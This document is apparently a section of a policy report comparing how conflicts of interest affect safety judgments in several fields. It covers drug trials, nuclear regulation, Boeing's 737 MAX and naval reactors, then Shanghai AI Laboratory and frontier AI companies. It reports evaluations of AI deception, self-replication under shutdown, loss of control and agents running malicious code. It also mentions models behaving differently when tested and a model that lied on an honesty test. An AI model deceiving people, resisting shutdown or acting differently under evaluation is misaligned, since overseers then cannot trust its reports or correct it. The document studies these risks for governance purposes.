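Differences in dose, trial length and patients explained almost none of the sponsorship effect. The main cause seems to be that companies selectively publish the trials that went well. Oostrom used data on some unpublished trials to estimate that the effect would shrink by 50 to 90 per cent if every trial were published, depending on how many missing trials one assumes. The estimates have wide margins of error, but they fit Dye's theory that companies benefit from staying silent when outsiders do not know what evidence exists.

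Public registration of trials is a partial remedy. From 2005, leading medical journals would publish a trial only if its organisers had publicly registered it before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect shrank afterwards, and it was smaller for registered trials than for unregistered trials. Other transparency rules arrived in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Registration also does not force anyone to publish results. Oostrom's main sample had results for only 23 per cent of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010.

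Trials by competitors are a poor check. Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 39 per cent when comparing company trials with mostly government or academic ones, but 83 per cent when all the trials had industry funding, because each side then had a product to sell. AI developers sometimes test each other's models, and those results probably warrant similar scepticism.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

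None of these studies looked at an institution that both builds a dangerous technology and decides whether it is safe. For that we have to rely on histories, which are weaker evidence about causes because an institution usually changes in several ways at once, and because people tend to study the ones that failed or did unusually well.

The US Atomic Energy Commission began work in 1947 as a government monopoly that made nuclear weapons and controlled reactor technology. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build nuclear power stations and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it, so the same five commissioners were responsible for both.

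The two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 a company wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's advisory committee of reactor experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee's reports on licence applications public. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

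In 1961 the US Atomic Energy Commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director, who reported to the commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In the mid-1960s they had Brookhaven National Laboratory update a 1957 study of the worst accident that a large reactor could cause. The original study had estimated up to 3,400 deaths, while the new work suggested there could be as many as 45,000. The commission did not publish the update, and released the working papers only in 1973, under legal pressure.

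The commission's division for developing reactors also controlled most of the money for safety research. The division's head, Milton Shaw, prioritized the breeder, a new type of reactor, and engineers at the national laboratories complained that he was underfunding work on the emergency cooling of ordinary power stations. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might escape before it reached an overheating core. Long public hearings began in 1972, and some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its cooling rules. The commission had withheld bad findings and, by controlling the research budget, had also made such findings less likely, which lowers s, the chance that testing detects a danger, as well as r.

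Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over development.

Separating nuclear regulation from promotion removed the formal conflict of interest but did not immediately produce a reliable judge. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the new regulator, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure acceptable safety, and that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced it. More than twenty years later, the regulator's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of 2001, then let the plant run almost seven weeks past that date. Workers found that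 acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the regulator had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. It is hard to say how much of this came from separating regulation from promotion, since the Three Mile Island accident also led to stricter rules, better training and an industry body whose inspectors visit each other's plants. Some supporters of nuclear power think that separation went too far and gave the regulator an interest of its own, because it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity. Congress partly agreed in 2024, when it ordered the regulator to add efficiency to its mission.

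### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has always relied on manufacturers' employees for much of the work of certifying aircraft. For decades the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to it. In 2005 it created a system that let manufacturers choose and manage them instead, and it extended this system to Boeing in 2009. By the time of the 737 MAX, a little over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

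The 737 MAX handled differently from earlier 737s because its engines were larger. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made the software about four times as powerful during development. Some FAA officials who needed to know about this change did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

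The US House transport committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on wrongly. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

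In the formula's terms, Boeing had a high s and a low r. It found the danger six years before the first crash, which an outside inspector with a few weeks might never have done, but the finding did not reach anyone who could act on it independently.

The FAA also made bad decisions with the information it did have. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The House committee also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. So a fully separate FAA team might have caught the problem, but we can't be confident that it would have.

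Congress kept delegation but reformed it. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say over which of a manufacturer's employees represent the agency, banned managers from interfering with them, and stopped the FAA from delegating approval of new safety-critical features until it had examined the assumptions behind them. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the scope for retaliation but not ended it, since managers could still affect these employees' salaries and lay-off rankings. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The fault was in manufacturing, which suggested that Boeing's problems extended beyond certification.

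There is still a fair case for delegation. Large US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person, mostly flying aircraft certified this way. The FAA would need thousands more engineers to do all the work itself, and they would know the designs less well than the manufacturer's engineers do. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound overall but needed improvement. The history supports the narrower conclusion that it is dangerous to let a builder's managers control the pay and careers of the people who judge its product.

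### Naval Reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, is the best argument for combining the two roles. Admiral Hyman Rickover set it up in the late 1940s. It designs the reactors for American submarines and aircraft carriers, oversees the companies that build them, trains the crews, and writes and enforces the safety rules. It needs no licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The programme reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, but it does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

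Several features of the programme could explain this:

- The director serves for eight years, much longer than most senior officers stay in a post, and so has to live with the results of earlier shortcuts.
- The programme's representatives in shipyards and laboratories report straight to headquarters, not to the managers they watch.
- It has no product to sell and no competitor to beat. The pressure to get ships to sea falls mostly on the fleet.
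- Crews sleep a short walk from the reactor, and an accident could close foreign ports to the whole nuclear navy.

The naval reactor programme also has more outside checks than its reputation suggests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee have reviewed new naval reactor designs, though they can't refuse a licence. A board that answers to the fleet's commanders examines the crews. Since the 1960s, public health and environmental agencies have taken their own samples in harbours that nuclear ships use, so a serious leak would be hard to hide, even though much about the reactors is secret.

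The programme has had cases of dishonesty. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's cooling water and forged the records. In 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the programme for cheating on exams at a reactor training site in South Carolina. Rickover received a letter of censure in 1985 for accepting gifts worth about $67,000 from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the Navy.

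No disaster ever led Congress to split the programme. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan signed an order that preserved its combined powers, and Congress later wrote them into law. So we cannot tell from this history whether separation would have made the programme better or worse.

The US Navy's reactor program shows that combining the roles is compatible with an excellent record, but not that it causes one. The Soviet navy also ran its own reactors with little outside control. Eight men died within weeks of a reactor accident on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and an explosion during refuelling at Chazhma Bay killed ten in 1985. Rickover's methods were also hard to reproduce elsewhere. Milton Shaw had trained under him, but Shaw's division at the Atomic Energy Commission neglected safety research.

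| Case | Who judged safety | What followed | Did separation cure the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | The agency that promoted nuclear power | Congress split it in 1974 | Partly, since the new regulator still favoured industry at times |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Largely Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Tighter FAA control from 2020 | Untested, because delegation continues |
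| Naval Reactors | The programme that builds the reactors | Congress kept the combined powers | Untested, because nobody separated the roles |

### How far the lessons apply to AI

All of these fields had clearer standards than frontier AI does. Gujarat limited soot and dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas, and auditors and rechecking staff used the same equipment and procedures, so they could settle a disagreement about a chimney by measuring it again. No comparable number exists for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent, and note that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The forensic experiment suggests that vague standards make bias worse, so allegiance may matter more in AI than it did in that experiment.

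Rechecking should still work for many individual tests. If a developer reports that a model solved 12 of 95 hacking tasks, a government institute could pick a fifth of the tasks at random and run them again on the same version of the model. The institute would need access to that version and to the developer's test set-up, but no agreement on what level of risk is acceptable. Rechecks would catch misreported scores but would not reveal tests that the developer ran but did not report, a problem that registration partly solved for drug trials.

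Rechecks can also give wrong results if what is being tested behaves differently during the visit. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off afterwards. An AI model that recognises a test poses a similar problem, but the developer may also be unaware that the model is behaving differently.

Real-world outcomes are much less informative for AI than for naval reactors. After 7,000 reactor-years without an accident, a standard statistical rule puts the yearly chance of one below about 1 in 2,300 per reactor, with 95 per cent confidence. That calculation assumes that the reactors are broadly similar and that each year is independent of the others. If a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the same method rules out only a risk above about 14 per cent per model, and even that treats the models as alike,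 when each is more capable than the last. A developer can therefore build a good record on everyday faults, but it can't use the Navy's argument for catastrophic ones.

The importance of penalties does carry over to AI. The Gujarat plants cut pollution when they expected accurate reports to lead to penalties, and the dirtiest plants had the most to fear. An accurate evaluation of a model may change little if nobody can delay the model's release or fine its developer. Enforcement power may also change little without accurate information. The FAA had ample power to ground the 737 MAX but lacked the test result that might have led it to do so.

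Random assignment is the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. The state had 34 to 42 audit firms to draw from in each year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model well. With three qualified evaluators, a developer has a one in three chance of drawing the one it would have picked, and each evaluator knows that it will soon be assigned to the same developer again. Learning how a developer's systems work also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better for complex cases such as financial audits. Paying evaluators a fixed fee from a common fund and preventing developers from cutting their terms short would not require a large pool of evaluators.

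## State laboratories that build and test models

The Atomic Energy Commission and Naval Reactors each used public money to build a dangerous technology and also judged its safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory has both roles in AI. It trains its own models, publishes safety evaluations and helps write China's AI standards, though it does not license other developers' models.

### A laboratory with two aims

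The laboratory opened in 2020 with state backing. *Profile*, from the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, lists it among China's "New R&D Institutes", publicly supported research bodies that can hire and manage more freely than traditional state institutes. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director since July 2024, was chief scientist of IBM's Watson group and later directed AI research at the retailer JD.com. He favours building artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and has also urged shifting investment towards safety.

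Most of the laboratory's models have Intern in their names. InternLM, a language model, appeared in 2023. InternVL handles images as well as text, and Intern-S1, from July 2025, is meant for scientific research. The laboratory publishes these models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Intern-S1 builds on a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and so does SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model that the laboratory trained to show that a model can be made safer without becoming less capable.

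That claim comes from the laboratory's guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", under which capability and safety, plotted on the two axes of a graph, should rise together along the diagonal. According to *R²AI* (2025), short dips below the line are tolerable, but staying below it increases the risk of catastrophe, while rising above it "may unnecessarily stall innovation". Under this principle, too much caution is therefore a mistake. The axes also have no natural units, so stretching one can move the same model from below the line to above it. Somebody has to decide how much safety matches a given gain in capability, and here the laboratory that builds the models makes that decision.

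In July 2025 the laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework together with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. For each risk, the framework asks evaluators to consider where a model will run, who or what might cause harm, and what the model would need to be able to do. Evaluators then compare the model with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome. The lines create three zones:

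- Green models are suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring.
- Yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- For red models, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

### The two risk reports

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these zones to 18 models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. None reached the red zone. Liu, Yu and colleagues added tests in five of the seven risk areas in a February 2026 update with the same title.

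| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 | New work in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | All green | Harder attack scenarios |
| AI research that escapes human control | All green | Agents that pick up bad habits from their own memory and tools |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of training on flawed data |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A scenario in which the agent's service keeps being shut down |
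| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Tests of ten newer models |
| Biology and chemistry | Could not rule out that most were yellow | None |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | None |

In July the laboratory could test the five proprietary models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only through the interfaces that the companies sell to ordinary customers. The models' safeguards were therefore on, and the laboratory could have mistaken a refusal to answer for an inability to answer. The other 13 models had public weights. The laboratory ran ten of them on its own machines and used hosted versions of the three largest.

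To test hacking, the laboratory used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving a quarter. On PACEbench, the laboratory's own test of more realistic attacks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 42 points out of 100. The laboratory proposed yellow lines at 40 per cent on CyBench and 50 points on PACEbench. It based these lines on the results it had just obtained, whereas evaluators ideally set thresholds in advance. Because both lines are above every existing score, they can warn about later models, but they are weak evidence that the current ones are safe.

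The models may also have been capable of more than the tests showed. Each got one run per CyBench puzzle and at most 30 messages, and even strong models reached that limit on the harder puzzles. Shanghai AI Lab states in the summary that no model crossed the yellow line for hacking, but concedes about 25 pages later that it cannot rule out that one did.

The biology results were more worrying. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, people with a relevant degree and hands-on experience scored 38 per cent, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both scored about 45 per cent. All 18 models beat the expert score on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, but that score came from only two people. The laboratory did not measure how much the models would help novices, and it called for more detailed study before drawing firmer conclusions.

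The February update covered 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, but did not assign any of them a zone. Instead, Liu and colleagues concluded that current risks were "manageable". On an expanded PACEbench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 33.5 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 second with 28. These scores are lower than the July record of 42, but the tasks and their weights had changed and no model took both versions, so readers can't tell whether hacking ability rose. Nor can they tell whether any model crossed the yellow line, because the update did not set a yellow line for the new version.

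Some of the February results concerned agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one experiment, agents searching for code online came across projects containing malicious code and went ahead in 82 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A written security reminder cut the rate to about 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but left it at 87 per cent for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

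The laboratory deserves credit for publishing individual models' scores, many of the settings and some of the prompts. It ran many of its July tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes it easier for others to repeat the work.

### How the laboratory rated its own models

Neither report includes a model that the laboratory trained, such as Intern-S1 or SafeWork-R1, so readers cannot compare those models' zones with the zones for Claude or Qwen.

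Size does not explain the omission. The July list included models with as few as 7 billion parameters (weights), and the laboratory had released an 8-billion-parameter InternLM that January. Intern-S1 came out just after testing for the first report closed on 10 July 2025, but it was six months old when testing for the second closed on 31 January 2026. In the February update, the laboratory said it chose models for variety in size, openness, generation and type, criteria that would not exclude its own models.

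The laboratory may have declined to grade its own work here to avoid a conflict of interest, but it has graded its own work elsewhere. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes training the model of that name with automated graders that rewarded safe and capable answers. It reports that the model scored about 47 per cent higher on safety tests, on average, than the Alibaba model it started from, and that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on safety. The developers concluded that improving safety and capability together, as the AI-45° Law recommends, is "not only feasible but also effective". The same laboratory had proposed that law, so it was judging its own theory as well as its own model.

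Those results cannot replace a zone rating, because the risk reports define "safe" differently. SafeWork-R1's developers mainly wanted a model that handles harmful requests well and reflects good values. In the July hacking tests, a model counted as safe if it could not hack. Meta's smallest Llama model got a perfect safety score on CyBench because it solved none of the tasks. A model could refuse nearly every harmful request and still be rated in the yellow zone once somebody removed its safeguards, which is easier when the weights are public.

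Readers also can't assume that the ratings of Alibaba's models apply to the models the laboratory built from them. In February, Liu and colleagues trained four open models on ordinary instructions mixed with faulty medical answers. When just 1 per cent of the mixture was faulty, dishonesty under pressure rose by about 30 percentage points in one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 24 points in a ByteDance model. Further training can evidently change a model's behaviour greatly, so every new version needs its own tests.

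Outsiders do not know whether the laboratory ran its risk tests on its own models. It had the software, the weights and the staff, so the tests would probably have required few extra resources. If it ran the tests and disliked the results, the public record would look the same as if it had never run them, which is the situation Dye described.

The main argument for letting builders judge safety is that they see more than outsiders do. In these two reports, the laboratory tested only other developers' models, and it had only an outsider's access to the proprietary ones. The reports contain no risk verdict based on whatever the laboratory knows about its own models from training them.

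### Mistakes in the reports

Several mistakes suggest the reports needed another careful reader. The most important concerns firewalls, programs that block malicious traffic. In February, Liu and colleagues wrote that no model had beaten any of the three well-maintained firewalls in PACEbench, and that doing so was beyond the current state of the art. But in their own table, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1 each beat one. The overall scores add up only if those successes are counted. Claude's 33.5 points, for example, include almost seven for the firewall. Much of the surrounding text repeats the July wording, so Liu and colleagues may have updated the table and forgotten to update the conclusion.

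The July report contains a smaller error of the same kind, as its text gives DeepSeek-V3 the 25 per cent CyBench score that the table lists for DeepSeek-R1. The new self-replication results in February covered only models from the previous report, not GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One summary also overstates the laboratory's results. When the laboratory tried to prevent dishonesty by removing flawed training data, it found only a partial improvement and called simple cleaning "insufficient". Yet the list of key findings at the end has the heading "Data cleaning is effective". The Cochrane reviewers found a similar pattern in company-sponsored drug studies.

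Anyone can find these mistakes by comparing the text with the tables, so they do not look like an attempt to deceive. They matter because many readers will see only the summary. An outside reviewer with no special access could have caught all of them in a few days.

### A builder who chairs the standards group

Zhou Bowen also chairs the AI safety group of China's national standards committee, and MERICS reports that his laboratory leads work on Chinese standards for large language models. This adds a conflict of interest beyond the one in the risk reports, because a biased standard can affect every later test that uses it, not just the assessment of the models covered in one report.

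If the group adopted PACEbench as the national test of hacking ability, with a yellow line at 50 points, Zhou's laboratory would have designed the test, proposed the pass mark and trained some of the models that had to pass. The group might also have to decide whether developers may certify their own models. A rule requiring outside testing would burden the laboratory as well as companies such as Alibaba. Zhou could sincerely favour self-certification because he knows how careful his own staff are.

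Stigler's theory suggests another danger, that a standard could require tests that a well-funded state laboratory can run easily and a small company cannot. There is no public evidence that Zhou has used the position this way, and Carpenter and Moss's standard for establishing capture requires more than a conflict of interest.

The case for appointing Zhou is that few people understand both frontier models and how to test them. A committee without any builders might write requirements that nobody can meet or that miss the real dangers. As chair, he has to work with the other members and cannot dictate a standard, and he has less power than the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission had. Still, the committee could keep his expertise and reduce the conflict of interest by having someone who does not work for a developer lead its work on tests and thresholds.

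### Other bodies that could check the laboratory

China did not take part in the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The following February, around the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart, but it is a coalition of existing organisations rather than a single testing agency like Britain's. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member, so the association is not clearly independent enough to judge the laboratory's models.

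The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is closer to a government institute. It does not compete to build frontier models. Since 2024 it has tested models' safety with an industry alliance, through which 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that December. However, AI companies belong to the alliance, and the ministry is responsible for developing the industry. CAICT could test Shanghai's models without judging its own work, but it would still answer to a ministry that wants Chinese AI to succeed.

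Concordia AI offers a third possibility. It does not train frontier models, and it describes itself as an independent social enterprise. In November 2025 it launched a platform that regularly compares models from Chinese and foreign developers on hacking, biological and chemical risks and loss of control. But it is also close to some of the developers. It wrote the framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory and collaborated on the July 2025 risk report. Its staff also wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) with staff of the Chinese developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), whose GLM-4.7 was among the models in Shanghai's February tests.

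Developers are more likely to use a framework they helped write, and Concordia may learn things by working with them that an outside critic would not. But an organisation that hopes to write the next framework with a developer runs the same risk of capture as an outside evaluator that hopes to be invited back.

### Public money and national interest

The laboratory does not depend on selling its models and gives their weights away. It may still want to help China succeed in AI, please the officials who fund it or protect its scientific reputation. MERICS describes state-backed laboratories as frontrunners in China's AI development, so the government has a stake in how their models are judged.

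Chinese models often did poorly on safeguards in the published results, which would be surprising if national loyalty had shaped those results. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab used a test called SOSBench to measure how often models refused dangerous biology requests. All five American proprietary models refused more often than any of the eight Chinese ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 96 per cent of requests when it reasoned before answering, and DeepSeek-V3 refused 13 per cent. In the February experiment with malicious code, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 went ahead in 3 to 21 per cent of cases after the security reminder, while the six Chinese models in the comparison did so in 60 to 89 per cent.

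This is good evidence against crude national favouritism, but weaker evidence about how the laboratory would treat its own models. Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with it for talent and prestige, so it has less to lose by exposing faults in their models than in its own.

The Chinese state also has good reason to want accurate reports from its laboratories, even unfavourable ones. Premier Li Qiang spoke about both development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the country's top leaders that April, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. A government that fears this may still prefer to receive frank reports in private, which would not help readers who see only the public ones.

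The case also doesn't show how Shanghai AI Laboratory would act if its best model produced an alarming result and a delay would let competitors get ahead. A builder's honesty matters most in that situation. The laboratory's models have mostly trailed those of the leading companies, and the developers it chose to represent the frontier in February were all companies. Its published record shows no instance of it holding back one of its own models because of a risk test, or releasing one despite a bad result.

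An easy next step would be to test the missing models. The laboratory could run its full set of risk tests on the next Intern model before releasing the weights, since it cannot recall them afterwards. It could publish the results alongside those of other developers, with yellow lines it had set in advance. CAICT or a university could then recheck a random sample, as in Gujarat. Once the weights are public, outsiders can test the model without an invitation, and the US institute CAISI has already evaluated other Chinese models. The laboratory would still control the training records and any unpublished results.

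## The record of safety teams inside companies

The leading AI companies have had frontier models produce alarming results when a delay would help competitors, a situation Shanghai AI Laboratory has mostly avoided. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ people to test the company's models, and each has published a policy on how it should respond to the results. Their record in 2026 includes models they held back, rules that critics accuse them of breaking, and accidents that outsiders learned about months later.

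### Who tests, who decides and who can overrule

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers, using warning levels they set in advance, and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as cross-functional, meaning its members come from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on its safeguards, and the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

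The framework has two thresholds. A model with High capability would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and the company's leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns, but it gets its briefings on safety tests from the executives whose decisions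 it reviews.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit company, and the committee belongs to the foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company's restructuring, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit board. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety testers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Next Web also reports that OpenAI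 moved safety work under its research division when an earlier head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Testers who work alongside the people building the models may find more problems, but their careers also depend on managers who want the models to succeed. Griffin and Tang's study of a credit rating agency suggests that distance from the business side makes judgments more accurate.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. At Google DeepMind, the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework left approval to internal councils, including the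 AGI Safety Council, which is led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The framework gave no specific role to a board committee like OpenAI's.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, found that nine of 12 companies' policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were in both groups. But each company decides for itself whether its conditions have been met. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

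These promises now have some legal backing. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice has a similar provision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both sets of requirements, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI may not release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above the level that OpenAI itself decides is acceptable.

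### When a company interprets its own rules

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accuses OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. In her reading, the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

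OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

The text gives OpenAI some support, because it lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments a company could use to show that a misaligned model would be harmless. But OpenAI would have to demonstrate that lack, and a company that cannot measure an ability is poorly placed to show that a model lacks it. The critics therefore seem to have the better case. More importantly, no independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI decided the meaning of the rule it was accused of breaking.

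Google had a similar dispute the same month, when it updated Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had run additional tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. Google may well have done all the necessary testing, but it had published no results for users to check.

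A precise numerical limit does not remove the problem either. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models.

Companies can also change their own safety rules. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's core promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety standards. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the promise had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could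 not bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

Karnofsky's explanation has some merit. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the best protection against capture is to reduce how much the firm has at stake in the judge's report. If a bad result no longer forces a ruinous pause, the testers have less reason to explain it away, so r, the share of bad findings that get reported, may rise. But the Gujarat factories cut their pollution only where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. Anthropic may now get more candid findings but act on them less.

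Gallagher is a campaigner, and she chose these cases because they looked like broken promises. She could find them partly because the companies publish detailed policies and reports. OpenAI's own report supplied the main evidence against it in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and a company that had published nothing would have been harder to catch. The legal penalties are small. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion at the time.

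### An outside report card

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public policies, research and reporting, plus a survey that the institute sent to the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports these results:

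| Company | Overall result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (first) |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | Fourth, up from sixth |
| xAI | Fail (seventh, down from fourth) |
| DeepSeek | Fail |
| Mistral | Fail |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger levels. The industry was weakest on existential safety, which covers measures for keeping control of far more capable systems.

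The finding about pause promises is the index's most solid contribution, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. The grades are harder to interpret because many of the reviewers already shared the institute's concerns, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about advanced AI. A different panel might have given every company a B or every company a D, though the choice of panel would matter less for the ranking.

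The index measures disclosure as well as safety. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and all three failing grades went to companies in that group. A careful company that disclosed little might have received a similar grade, though careless companies may also be secretive. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use the models.

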